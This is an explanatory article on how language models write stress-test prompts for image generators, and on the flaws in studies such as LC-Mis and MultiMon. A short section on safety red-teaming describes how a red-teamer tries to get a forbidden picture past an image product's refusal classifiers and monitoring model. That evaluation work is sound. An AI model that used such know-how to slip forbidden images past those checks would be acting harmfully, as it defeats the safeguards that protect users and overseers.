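# Using language models to write stress-test prompts for image generators, and how such tests can mislead

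## Why image generators are tested with unusual combinations

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Google's Nano Banana and the image models in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Prompt fidelity is how fully a picture shows what its prompt describes. Evaluators test it with stress tests, which are sets of prompts chosen to make a generator fail. Many of these prompts combine two things that seldom appear together, such as iced coke and a tea cup. Evaluators now often use large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, to invent these pairs.

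Ordinary prompts no longer separate the strong generators from one another. GenEval, a test from 2023, covers a few objects at a time with their colours, numbers and positions. Scores on it have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). That paper tests more than twenty generators on 801 much harder prompts. The best, Nano Banana Pro, met every hard requirement in 23.9% of the scored cases. One prompt describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Generators usually get the light and textures right but point the needle in the wrong direction.

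### From prompt to picture

Most generators with published designs have three parts, described in *What the DAAM* (2022), a study of how Stable Diffusion connects words to regions of a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, roughly one list per word. A second network starts from random noise and gradually removes it, guided by those numbers. A decoder then expands the result into a full picture. The second network works on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this arrangement because training models that work directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of processor time.

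The network learns its job from captioned pictures that developers have deliberately spoiled with noise. In flow matching, the variant that many recent generators use, a half-spoiled picture is a plain mixture:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

Here x_0 is the clean picture, x_1 is pure noise, and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction from picture to noise, x_1 − x_0. To make a new picture the program begins with noise at t = 1 and steps backwards, each time subtracting a small multiple of the predicted direction v:

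x_(t−Δt) = x_t − Δt · v(x_t, t)

Thirty steps are enough in the experiments in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026). This basic procedure does not compare the finished picture with the prompt.

The words of a prompt shape the picture through a mechanism called attention. In Stable Diffusion, each patch of the emerging picture spreads a set of weights, adding up to one, over the words, and a word with more weight has more effect on that patch. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing guarantees each word a high weight in any patch, and if a word has little weight everywhere, its object is missing from the picture. Problems can also start earlier, in the text encoder. *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation* (Tong,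 Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced missing objects to prompts with correlated words, which skew the encoded text and therefore the noise removal it guides. Slight changes in word order that kept the meaning intact also changed the attention weights and the picture.

Newer designs handle text better. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses a language model as the text encoder, and its listed reasons include rare concepts and relations between several objects. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single network that processes the encoded prompt and the picture together. Generators of this kind still omit objects. Baek and colleagues found that FLUX.1-Dev, an open generator with this design, scored 0.81 on prompts with two named objects and 0.18 on prompts with six. They also found that the picture the program was heading toward in the early steps agreed with the final one about an object's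 presence only 41% of the time, compared with 97% in the middle steps. A wrong container for the coke is therefore probably in place well before the last steps, which mostly add detail.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the leading commercial products. OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model removes noise in this way, builds the picture piece by piece, or combines the two, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and web search to the process. Such additions can change the results considerably. When Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite their prompts before passing them to GPT-Image-2.5, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, with the largest gains on prompts that required a calculation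 or exact lettering. This suggests that some of the original pictures were wrong because the image model had not worked out what to draw. A stress test of a commercial product measures all of these steps together, and the evaluator may not know what they are.

### The tea cup and the glass

Early image generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, drew iced coke in a glass when given the prompt "a tea cup of iced coke". The picture looks good and the drink is right, but the tea cup is missing. The glass is a latent concept, which is something absent from the prompt that replaces something in it.

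The usual explanation is that pictures of iced coke mostly show it in a glass, so a generator trained on them produces the glass along with the drink, and the words "tea cup" have too little influence to prevent this. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. In prompts describing scenes contrary to nature, the researchers replaced the names of the key objects or properties with descriptions, on the theory that a familiar name calls up a familiar image. Scores improved for all ten open generators tested, but only by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Names seem to play a part, though apparently a small one in prompts of that kind.

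Substitution is easy to confuse with omission, where a named object is missing and nothing in particular has replaced it. Chefer and colleagues call omission "catastrophic neglect" and give the example of "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", for which Stable Diffusion drew the bowl but no cat. In the third kind of failure, the objects may all be present, but a property appears in the wrong place. For "a brown banana and a green bear", a generator trained with the method of *TILT* (2026) drew both but swapped their colours. Strong commercial models still make this mistake. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt called for paisley-patterned pyramids at Giza and Nano Banana Pro spread the paisley over the entire image.

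Some failures are hard to classify. *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark of visual metaphors, includes a prompt for a claw machine, the arcade game with a grabbing arm, filled with business professionals. The generator Z-Image filled it with ordinary toy balls. The benchmark classes this as an omission because the professionals are missing, but toy balls are what one expects in a claw machine, so the case looks much more like the glass of coke. In an example from *TILT*, a prompt for a green bus and a purple microwave produced a green bus and a purple bus. The unwanted object here is a copy of one the prompt did name. Pictures can also go wrong in ways these three kinds don't cover. *FineGRAIN* (2025) grades generators on 27 failure modes, including garbled lettering and misdrawn social interactions.

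Evaluators have a practical reason to separate substitution from other failures. Omission becomes more common as prompts get longer, even when all the objects are ordinary, as the fall from 0.81 to 0.18 shows. Substitution can happen with only two things in the prompt, if one of them is strongly associated with something else. A test that only adds more objects will therefore find many failures but reveal little about the generator's habitual pairings.

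### What an unusual pair can reveal

A generator that draws a perfect cup of tea may have combined a cup with a drink, or it may have reproduced a scene that appeared thousands of times in its training data, and the picture doesn't show which. Testing it with iced coke in a tea cup makes reproduction much less likely, if not impossible, as long as the pair really is rare in the training data. *Replace in Translation* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) observes that this odd scene is one replacement away from two common ones, coke in a glass and tea in a tea cup. If a generator can draw both of those but not coke in a tea cup, the problem is combining coke with a tea cup, since it can already draw each of them in a familiar scene.

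Lei and colleagues used familiar scenes as a control for rare ones. They took 113 rare pairs from LC-Mis, a dataset that Zhao and colleagues built in 2024 using a language model in a four-phase loop. Google's Gemini-3-Pro then wrote a common counterpart for each pair. Another model scored the pictures from 0 to 1 for whether both things were present and in the right relation. The ten open generators scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the familiar pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. Every generator did worse on the rare pairs, by 0.07 to 0.15.

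| Generator | Familiar pairs | Rare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The gap is consistent, which is good evidence that these generators draw familiar combinations more reliably than new ones. Its size is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues assembled LC-Mis to exhibit failures, so a rare pair picked at random might cause less trouble. And a score of 0.90 means that the newer open generators handle most of these pairs, which earlier ones often got wrong. Evaluators have responded with more demanding prompts. Li and colleagues extended the LC-Mis pairs to groups of three and five things. The contrary-to-common-sense prompts of Hu and colleagues include a football team that celebrates after finishing with the lowest score. Nano Banana Pro got 27.8% of that category fully right, and FLUX.2-dev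 3.6%. Such prompts involve much more than a noun pair, though, so a failure is harder to trace to a cause.

In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) survey negation, counting and spatial relations. They similarly conclude that generators that can handle each one alone fail badly when a prompt combines several.

### Why evaluators turned to language models

A thousand everyday nouns yield almost half a million pairs, but most are useless as tests. Many are familiar, and many others do not suggest a scene. A good test pair combines two common things that rarely appear together and that a viewer can recognise at a glance. People are slow to think of such pairs and come up with few. Li and colleagues started with 126 pairs from LC-Mis.

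A language model has processed a lot of text about which drinks go in which vessels, and it can produce a hundred unusual pairings in a minute. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, estimate how unlikely the things in LC-Mis were to appear together, then write sentences for the least likely groups. Lei and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro generate 3,000 candidate scenarios for their main benchmark, starting from textbook principles in physics, biology and other subjects. People no longer had to invent the scenarios, but sorting them still took considerable effort. Five of the paper's authors reviewed them and kept 1,092 (36.4%), rejecting the others mainly because the expected picture was ambiguous or the reasoning behind it did not work.

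Language models learn which combinations are unusual largely from text, while image generators learn from captioned pictures, so a combination that is unusual for one may not be unusual for the other. For example, a pairing that people don't bother to write about may be common in photographs.

### Drawing ability and safety

Evaluators also use machine-written prompts for safety red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a system produce harmful output. OpenAI describes two layers of protection around ChatGPT Images 2.0: classifiers that refuse some requests before they reach the image model, and a monitoring model that checks both user-supplied and generated images. A red-teamer tries to get a forbidden picture past both. Red-teamers would not count Coke in a glass as a failure, because it violates no policy. The worst result for safety is a forbidden scene drawn exactly as described,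 even though its prompt fidelity is perfect.

Drawing failures can also distort red-teaming results. If a generator regularly replaces an unusual harmful object with a common harmless one, a red-teamer will record no violation, even though no safeguard intervened. A better generator with the same safeguards might produce the harmful picture. Refusals cause the reverse problem in a stress test, because a blocked request yields no picture from which to judge drawing ability.

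### The five steps of a test

A stress test with machine-written pairs usually runs as follows.

1. Propose pairs. The evaluator gives a language model instructions, often with some seed pairs, which are failing pairs that people have already found. The model returns new pairs, or a pattern, meaning a described family of pairs such as "beverage and wrong container".
2. Phrase the prompts. "A tea cup of iced coke" puts the drink in the cup. "A tea cup and iced coke" does not, and a glass standing next to an empty cup would be a correct picture of it.
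3. Generate the images, normally several for each prompt, since each one starts from different noise and may turn out differently.
4. Judge them. The judge, a person or a model, decides whether each image matches its prompt. A judge who looks only for a cold brown drink in some vessel will accept the glass.
5. Compute a failure rate. The failure yield is the share of proposed pairs that the generator fails to draw: 40 failures from 100 proposed pairs give a yield of 40%. If the evaluator first discards 50 of the pairs as unsuitable and all 40 failures are among the remaining 50, the rate among the pairs actually tested is 80%.

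## Prompting a language model for new pairs and new patterns

People built the LC-Mis dataset, from which later researchers took many of their rare pairs, by working in a loop with a language model and an image generator. They wrote the instructions and judged the pictures. The language model was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model now far behind the best, and the generator was Midjourney, a commercial service. *Lost in Translation* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes the instructions given to the language model and samples of its replies, so readers can see fairly well who contributed what.

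The work took six rounds in four phases. People found the first failing pairs. GPT-3.5 then added more pairs of the same kinds, suggested new kinds, and finally crossed the kinds with one another. According to the project page for *Lost in Translation*, repeating the last three phases would quickly enlarge the dataset.

### Fifty seed pairs

The researchers started with 50 seed pairs, which they sorted into eight patterns. Four of the eight involve a latent concept, like the glass that replaces the tea cup. The patterns they name include drinks in the wrong container, local food in a foreign place, mismatched outfits, and animals in the wrong habitat.

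GPT-3.5 already had a part in this phase. In the first instruction, the researchers asked it for pairs of a drink and an "erroneous container", gave iced coke and a tea cup as the example, and limited each noun to three words. The reply began with coffee in a champagne flute and orange juice in a coffee mug. In the next phase, the researchers included both pairs among the examples they gave the model. The project page credits the seeds to people alone, but human and machine pairs were not clearly separated from the start.

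Given a second instruction, GPT-3.5 turned each pair into five prompts. Each prompt had to combine the two things in one picture while each "remains a distinct entity", and it could add no other objects or people. For the coke and the tea cup, all five prompts put the drink in the cup. One ends with "cold fogging up", which describes condensation. People mostly see condensation on a cold glass, so the wording may make a generator more likely to draw a glass. The wording can't fully explain the failure, since the plain prompt "a tea cup of iced coke" failed too.

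### More pairs of the same kind

The phase 2 instruction for the drinks pattern is to write 30 new pairs without using any noun in more than one pair. It includes 16 examples marked positive and 13 marked negative, and defines a positive pair as a common drink and a common container that people do not normally use for it. It also includes a description of the coke failure.

The labels do not follow that rule. A mojito in a highball glass, which is how bars normally serve it, is labeled positive, and so is hot tea in a coffee mug. A smoothie in a tea cup and cold brew coffee in a wine glass are labeled negative, though few people drink them that way. An iced latte in a soda can is positive, but an iced mocha in one is negative.

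Perhaps the labels record Midjourney's results, with "positive" meaning that it failed. That would explain the two soda cans, since one picture could have come out wrong and the other right. But the instruction would then describe the examples incorrectly, because it defines a positive pair by its unusual container. Either way, GPT-3.5 received a rule that didn't match its examples. An evaluator who wants a language model to learn from results would do better to label pairs "drawn correctly" and "drawn wrongly", and to treat unusualness separately.

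The printed reply also breaks the rule against repeating nouns. Its 30 pairs use only 21 different containers. The teapot and the margarita glass appear three times each, and Sprite appears twice. Many of the drinks are also close to the original one, so Diet Coke in a teapot and Pepsi in a champagne bucket are not very different tests from iced coke in a tea cup.

Another defect is that some of the pairs hide the drink, as with soda in a whiskey flask, gin and tonic in a coffee thermos, and whiskey in a juice box. Even a perfect picture of one of these would show a closed container, so nobody could tell from it whether the generator had understood the request. The instruction to the language model doesn't require both things to be visible.

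GPT-3.5 eventually kept returning variations on pairs the researchers already had, so asking for more of the same kind gained them little. They gave this repetition as their reason for looking for new patterns.

### From 499 pairs to 173

The main experiment covered 499 pairs, with five prompts per pair and four images per prompt, for a total of 2,495 prompts and 9,980 images. People then graded each pair from level 1 to level 5 (a later section covers how they judged the images). Midjourney produced no correct image among the 20 for 272 pairs (55%), which put them at level 5. Zhao and colleagues kept 173 of those as latent-concept cases. The card for the published data, *A tea cup of iced coke*, attributes the 173 to the four latent-concept patterns that people had summarised, so the narrowing from 499 pairs to 173 seems to describe only the first two phases.

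Level 5 is a demanding standard, so the 173 pairs that meet it are extreme cases. If Midjourney gets a pair wrong nine times out of ten, and the images are independent, the chance that all 20 images are wrong is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so even a pair that fails this often would usually not reach Level 5.

### Asking for new patterns

The phase 3 instruction is longer, because it contains the researchers' whole theory of the failure. It asks for patterns whose pairs, A and B, meet several conditions:

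- A and B are both very common things.
- They belong together in one picture, for example as a wrapper and the thing inside it, or as a foreground and a background.
- They almost never appear together in the training data of image generators.
- A hidden third thing, C, always appears with A in that data.
- B and C are of the same kind but look very different.

If A is iced coke and B is the tea cup, C is the glass. The instruction also gives five positive patterns, such as "mismatched outfits", and three negative ones, such as food in its appropriate container. GPT-3.5 had no access to the training data, so it could only guess whether a pair met the third and fourth conditions. The claim that the pairs are rare remained untested.

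GPT-3.5 proposed nine new patterns. The printed part of its reply contains five, each with an example and an explanation. A violin in a football stadium fits the theory reasonably well, with a concert hall as the likely C. A rocket in a desert landscape does not fit, because rockets often appear in deserts in photographs and science fiction. An orange with a salt shaker has no obvious C. The five explanations are about visual contrast and incongruity, and none names a C. This suggests that GPT-3.5's patterns reflect the requirement that the pairs be odd, but not the idea that one thing displaces another.

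Zhao and colleagues write that the pairs GPT-3.5 proposed for the new patterns "don't achieve the expected effect", and they blame the lack of guidance from pairs already tested on images. Instead, they asked the model only for lists, for example of the most unlikely places to store a pearl necklace. It named ten, including a bird's nest, a fish tank, a toilet bowl and a compost bin. The researchers then picked items from two such lists and combined them, relying on their own experience of what image generators get wrong.

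They tested 15 pairs from each of six patterns.

| New pattern | Pairs at level 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Sport and unconventional equipment | 13 |
| Jewellery and improper storage | 11 |
| Musical instrument and inappropriate venue | 11 |
| Flower and unconventional vase | 10 |
| Sports equipment and mismatched location | 10 |
| Household appliance and incorrect room | 8 |

With 15 pairs per row, the differences between neighbouring rows mean very little. The gap between 13 and 8 might be real, but it could easily come from the choice of pairs.

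### Crossing two patterns

In the last phase, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 two patterns and had it swap their halves. For example, combining "drinks and drink containers" with "jewellery and storage places" gives drinks in storage places and jewellery in drink containers. The instruction spelled out the swap with letters, so the model only had to find pairs that fit the new patterns. It produced coffee in a fish tank and a diamond ring in a soda can.

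Crossing patterns is an easy way to get more of them. Ten patterns can form 45 combinations of two, and each combination gives two blends, for a total of 90. Zhao and colleagues tried twelve blends, again with 15 pairs each.

| Blended pattern | Pairs at level 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Sport and wrong drink container | 15 |
| Jewellery and drink container | 12 |
| Unconventional equipment and drink | 12 |
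| Location and misplaced household appliance | 12 |
| Incorrect room and local food | 12 |
| Drink and flower vase | 11 |
| Household appliance and location outside its origin | 11 |
| Drink and jewellery storage | 10 |
| Flower and drink container | 10 |
| Musical instrument and historical site | 10 |
| Sports equipment and wrong type of room | 10 |
| Endangered species and musical scene | 9 |

The total is 134 of 180, or 74%, slightly better than the patterns that were combined. Zhao and colleagues were surprised at how closely the results matched their expectations, and took the results as a sign that GPT-3.5 could combine unrelated patterns.

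A high yield is less informative here, though. The original failure was interesting because a glass and a tea cup both hold drinks, so a glass can stand in for the cup. The blend "sport and wrong drink container" failed every time, but it is much harder to say what would replace what in it, or even what a correct picture would look like. The ring in the soda can has the same defect as the soda in the flask, because a faithful picture may show only the can.

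The instruction given to GPT-3.5 contains the typo "Impre storage" where the researchers meant "improper storage". The model replied with a pattern called "Imperial storage" and offered champagne in a treasure chest and tea in an ornate jewellery box. Champagne in a chest is not a strange picture. The typo probably changed what the model proposed, and only someone who reads the replies would notice.

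### Recounting the 70%

Zhao and colleagues report that the new patterns reached a level 5 rate of 70%, and they present this as GPT-3.5 outdoing human experts. The rate comes from 63 of the 90 pairs supplied by the six new patterns in the first table. But GPT-3.5 had proposed nine patterns, and if the other three had also supplied 15 pairs each, the overall rate could be anywhere from 47% to 80%. The three may be missing because the table covers only patterns the researchers class as latent-concept. In that case, the 70% applies only to the patterns that turned out to be suitable, and the rate for all of GPT-3.5's proposals is still unknown.

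The published files do not help much, because their counts differ from those in the appendix. The dataset card lists 90 level 5 pairs from six new patterns in the phase 3 file, but according to the appendix, the researchers tested 90 pairs and only 63 reached level 5. Either the file contains every tested pair, with some wrongly labeled level 5, or the researchers kept searching until they had 15 failures per pattern. For phase 4, the card lists 76 level 5 pairs from "6 merged patterns", while the appendix reports 134 from twelve blends. The six blends with the most level 5 pairs total only 74, two fewer than the card lists.

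These pairs need to be run again before they are used as known failures, because the ratings apply to the version of Midjourney that was online on 1 October 2023. Other generators may give different results, according to the card. In a July 2024 recheck on the project page, DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 all still did poorly on the tea cup prompt when it was worded simply. An elaborate prompt written by GPT-4 helped, though not reliably.

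The 70% also can't be compared directly with the 55% from the main experiment, which is the obvious human figure to use. The 70% comes from latent-concept patterns alone, whereas the main experiment seems to have covered all eight original patterns, including the four that do not involve a latent concept. If the 99 complete failures that Zhao and colleagues set aside all came from those four, then at most 400 of the 499 pairs belonged to the latent-concept patterns. Their yield would be at least 173 out of 400, or 43%, and could be well above 70%, so we can't tell from these totals which side did better. GPT-3.5 also added many of the 499 pairs, so the 55% doesn't measure the human experts' work alone.

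The researchers turned to lists because GPT-3.5's own pairs had disappointed them, and they made the combinations themselves. By then they had seen thousands of Midjourney pictures, and they chose pairs they thought likely to fail. The 70% yield therefore reflects their experience as well as the lists.

The evidence supports a more modest claim. GPT-3.5 suggested categories that the researchers had not thought of, such as jewellery in the wrong storage place, and supplied long lists of items for them. This was useful because repetition had brought the work to a halt. The blends are better evidence of the model's own ability than the 70%, because GPT-3.5 proposed pairs for them directly, although people had chosen what to blend. A fair comparison would give people and the model the same patterns, ask each for the same number of pairs, and test every pair they produced.

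### What newer studies ask for

*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory closely related to the one in the phase 3 instruction. Under its definition, A "contextually" contradicts B if the generator associates A with C, and C is incompatible with B. One of the paper's examples is a butterfly in a beehive, where the generator draws a flower because it associates butterflies with flowers. Here B and C need not be two objects of the same kind, so the definition also covers poses, actions and properties. A boxer doing a split qualifies, because generators associate boxers with standing and fighting.

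The researchers gave ChatGPT this definition, had it write candidate prompts, and had people discard those in which the contradiction was unclear. The result is ContraBench, a set of 40 prompts. The researchers also ran the generators on Whoops, an older collection of 500 human-devised scenes that defy common sense, and on 100 of those scenes they considered especially hard. GPT-4o graded each picture from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the average by 20.

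| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| Whoops, 500 prompts | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Whoops-Hard, 100 prompts | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| ContraBench, 40 prompts | 57.5 | 57.2 |

This is a better comparison between human and machine ideas than the 70% figure. ChatGPT's prompts were much harder than the average scene in Whoops. Compared with the selected hundred, they were about as hard for Stable Diffusion 3 and easier for FLUX. According to the stated procedure, people filtered the candidates for clarity, not failure, so the low scores don't simply come from keeping the prompts that failed. But there are only 40 prompts, and Huberman and colleagues do not say how many candidates ChatGPT wrote to get them. Even the filtered list has doubtful entries, such as "A tower with two hands", which could describe an ordinary clock tower.

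Role reversals also go beyond unusual pairs. ContraBench includes a prompt for a man giving an elephant a piggyback ride, and *FineGRAIN* includes one for a unicorn riding a man on the moon. A man and an elephant are not an unusual pair, so the first prompt is difficult because of who carries whom, which a list of noun pairs cannot express.

Another change is to have the language model predict what will go wrong. GPT-3.5 never named the C in its proposals. In *DCR*, a study of video generators, Kang and Zwicker (2026) had a language model replace the rare element in each prompt with its most frequent counterpart, so that a snowy beach became a tropical one. They did this for a repair method, but the rewritten prompt is also a prediction that an evaluator can check. The prediction was correct for the snowy beach, since the video generator Mochi produced much the same sunny beach from both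 prompts. On their 400 rare but physically possible prompts, Mochi produced the common version instead in 47% of its videos, according to GPT-4o.

The predictions are not always right. For "a glowing clay pot", the language model's counterpart was a clay pot in natural light, which implied that the glow would be lost. Mochi lost the pot instead and drew a glowing sphere. Kang and Zwicker reviewed a sample of the cases that their repair method had failed to fix, and found that 12% had fallen back on something the counterpart did not cover. The judge also came from the same family of models as the rewriter, so the two may share biases about what the common version is. The researchers had not yet compared the judge's verdicts with human ones.

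The largest change is automatic feedback. Zhao and colleagues attributed their disappointing pairs to the lack of image results in the instruction, and people had to pass the results back to the model. Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated this step in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026). They started with 150 ordinary captions. Gemini 2.5 Flash added, removed or replaced one thing at a time, making up to four edits in a row, and the target generator drew three images for each edited caption. Gemini then judged whether the images matched the caption.

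The researchers used about 1,200 edits and their results to build what they call a constitution, a short written list of strategies that work and strategies that don't. To improve the list, a language model read it and predicted which edits had caused a mismatch, and the list was revised when predictions were wrong. This saves money because revising the list requires no new images. For Google's Imagen 4, prediction accuracy on held-out edits rose from 82% to 92%.

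Gemini then used the list as a guide for editing captions that had not been used to write it. The figures below give the percentage of captions for which Gemini produced a failure within four edits.

| Generator | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 71 | 87 |
| Imagen 4 | 84 | 97 |
| GPT-Image 1 | 91 | 99 |

Feedback helps, but Gemini did well without it, partly because of how failures are counted. The lowest of three scores decides each attempt, and Gemini has four attempts, so a caption can fail on any of up to twelve images. A generator that got one image in seven wrong at random would fail at least once in twelve about 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues counted a failure only when all 20 images were wrong. The two kinds of percentage are therefore hardly comparable, and they don't show that newer language models are better at finding failures.

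One strategy for DALL-E 3 is to combine things that rarely occur together. Zhao and colleagues started with the same idea as a hunch, but here it was drawn from results. Two strategies for GPT-Image are to remove a main subject and to remove the object of a verb. If someone deletes the frisbee from a caption about a man throwing a frisbee, a generator that draws the shortened caption correctly has made no mistake, even though the picture no longer matches the original caption. Either the judge or the language model that wrote the list seems to have mixed up the two captions, an error much like the one in the mojito labels. Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate the generator's weaknesses from the judge's.

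Some recent instructions don't ask for unusual combinations. For one of its test sets, *DOS* (2025) asked a language model for 50 pairs of objects with a similar shape or silhouette, "even if they are unrelated in nature". Such a pair can be common, and most people can check the similarity at a glance. *InfiHall-Bench* (2026) goes further. Its instruction asks for "hard but fair" prompts with common objects and familiar scenes, and excludes rare concepts and unnatural situations. The instruction also names three generators that should fail on the prompts, all versions of a model called Infinity, though a language model is unlikely to have much information about those systems' weaknesses unless someone shows it their pictures. With familiar scenes, an evaluator can rule out rarity as the cause of a failure. But such prompts seldom conflict with what the generator usually draws, so they are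 a poor way to find more failures like the glass of coke.

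## Deriving patterns from observed failures

In Zhao and colleagues' loop, GPT-3.5 proposed new patterns from a theory of the failure, without any image results. An evaluator can instead collect failures first and then look for what they have in common. People can do this without a language model. *FineGRAIN* analysed users' complaints about image generators, sorted them into 11 broad kinds and then 27 narrow ones, and used 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each narrow kind. A language model can sort far more examples. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which covers AI agents rather than image generators, turned 1,244 failures into 536 written descriptions and counted the failures behind each one.

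The clearest test of this approach for image generators is MultiMon, a system that Tong, Jones and Steinhardt built around GPT-4 and described in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023).

### How MultiMon works

If a system gives the same output for two inputs that mean different things, at least one of the outputs must be wrong. Many generators of the time processed prompts with the text encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches captions with pictures. If CLIP turns "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" into nearly the same numbers, the generator has little information for drawing them differently. MultiMon can therefore look for failures using text alone.

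1. Search. A program compares every pair of sentences in a large collection, once with CLIP and once with DistilRoBERTa, a text-only model. Both comparisons use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The program drops pairs that DistilRoBERTa scores above 0.7, because they may be paraphrases. From the rest it keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP finds most alike.
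2. Name the failure. GPT-4 reads the 150 pairs and lists the general mistakes behind them. The instruction asks for descriptions specific enough that someone could reliably produce more examples.
3. Write new instances. GPT-4 takes one description at a time and writes 82 new pairs in two batches.

The limit of 150 reflects how much text a language model could process at once in 2023. The search found 2.1 million qualifying pairs among about 617,000 photo captions from MS-COCO, and 34,000 in SNLI, a set of sentences for testing inference.

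GPT-4 named 14 types of failure across the two collections. The last column below gives the success rate, the percentage of new pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

| Type | What differs between the sentences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Whether something happens or not | 100 |
| Quantifiers | Few apples or many apples | 98.7 |
| Time | A flower that is blooming or will bloom | 96.2 |
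| Roles | Who is pushing whom | 91.5 |
| Absence or presence | A landscape with or without a river | 91.5 |
| Spatial relations | A cat on top of a car or underneath it | 89.6 |
| Subtle differences | Small changes of meaning or connotation | 86.6 |
| Numbers | Two children or four | 72.0 |
| Near-synonyms | Words close in meaning | 65.9 |
| Intensity | Light rain or a heavy downpour | 62.5 |
| Subject identity | A man or a woman | 62.2 |
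| Action or state | A car driving or parked | 41.5 |
| Attributes | Colour, size and the like | 35.3 |
| Homonyms | Two meanings of one word | 1.2 |

### Similar encodings and wrong pictures

"Success" here means only that CLIP encodes the two sentences almost alike, not that a generator drew a bad picture. The researchers chose 0.88 as the threshold because the error rate in the pictures jumped to roughly 65% at about that similarity. Many pairs near the threshold therefore cause no error.

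The measure also gives high scores to some pairs that CLIP should encode similarly, because near-synonyms may call for the same picture. One of GPT-4's pairs contrasts a couple getting married with a couple about to get married, and a single wedding photograph could illustrate both. Another pair includes a forest with no trees, and it is hard to say what a correct picture of that would be.

To check the generated images, two of the authors labelled 400 of them, from 100 MultiMon pairs and 100 baseline pairs, without knowing which were which. The paper's introduction lists Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, DALL-E, and Midjourney 5.1 as the generators used, but the fuller description of the experiment omits DALL-E. For each image, the labellers saw both sentences and chose the one it matched, or neither. A pair counted as a failure if either of its images got a wrong answer. The generators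 failed on 80.0% of the MultiMon pairs and 20.5% of the baseline pairs. If the two images in a pair fail independently, these rates correspond to failures on about 55% and 11% of individual images.

The baseline still used GPT-4 to name patterns and write new pairs, but gave it random caption pairs instead of pairs that CLIP confuses. GPT-4 still found "patterns" in them and wrote plausible pairs, which shows that a language model can explain failures that don't exist.

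Some of the gap may come from how the pairs are worded. MultiMon's sentences often differ by a word or two, while a typical baseline pair, "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall", is easy to match to pictures. When two images look the same and the labeller has to guess, at least one answer will be wrong three times out of four. It is fair to count this as a failure for few and many apples, but not for the wedding, where one picture could fit both sentences. The labellers marked only about 9% of MultiMon's pairs as describing the same picture, though, so these unfair cases can't account for most of the gap.

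### GPT-4 without the evidence

The researchers also asked GPT-4 for failures without showing it any pairs. It named only two of the 14 types, homonyms and subtle differences, and the new pairs it wrote for them had an average success rate of 29.3%.

The 29.3% average without the evidence is comparable to the 44% average for the same two types with it, not to the 71% average over all 14 types. With the evidence, the success rate for subtle differences rose from 53.7% to 86.6%, while the rate for homonyms fell from 4.9% to 1.2%. The problem with homonyms seems to be how GPT-4 writes the pairs, because when Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote pairs from GPT-4's description of homonyms, 51.1% of them succeeded. Tong and colleagues infer that GPT-4 describes a failure badly when it has no examples, but the support for this is weak because only one of the two types improved with the evidence.

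The count of two against 14 is much stronger evidence, but the 14 types are only those derived from the observed failures, so a sound guess outside that list would not have counted. The printed instruction also mentions only "an embedding model" (any model that turns text into numbers), so GPT-4 may not have known that the target was CLIP. Homonyms are a reasonable guess about such models in general, but they weren't much of a problem for CLIP in the pairs GPT-4 wrote.

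These numbers are for GPT-4 in 2023 and should not be applied to newer models. A current model could probably name many of the 14 types unaided, since researchers have written a great deal about negation, counting and spatial relations, and MultiMon's own list is public. But it would be recalling the known faults of older systems. For a generator released last month, however capable the language model, it could only guess which of those faults remain and would have no way to know about new ones.

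The ablation can't show how much evidence of failures helps a newer model. Kalibhat and colleagues found that a list of strategies drawn from their earlier results helped Gemini, but they measured only whether it could cause a failure at all, which is easier than naming the different kinds. ContraBench showed that guessing can also produce hard prompts. In the MultiMon study, stronger models found more types of failure from the same evidence, with GPT-4 finding 14, Claude 11 and GPT-3.5 eight.

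GPT-4 could also find only patterns that the sentences contained. Differences in time came only from MS-COCO, and differences in number only from SNLI. None of the 14 types covers noun pairs like "beverage and wrong container". Captions rarely describe coke in a tea cup because there are few photographs of it. CLIP may also encode "tea cup" and "glass" quite differently, in which case the substitution happens later, during image generation.

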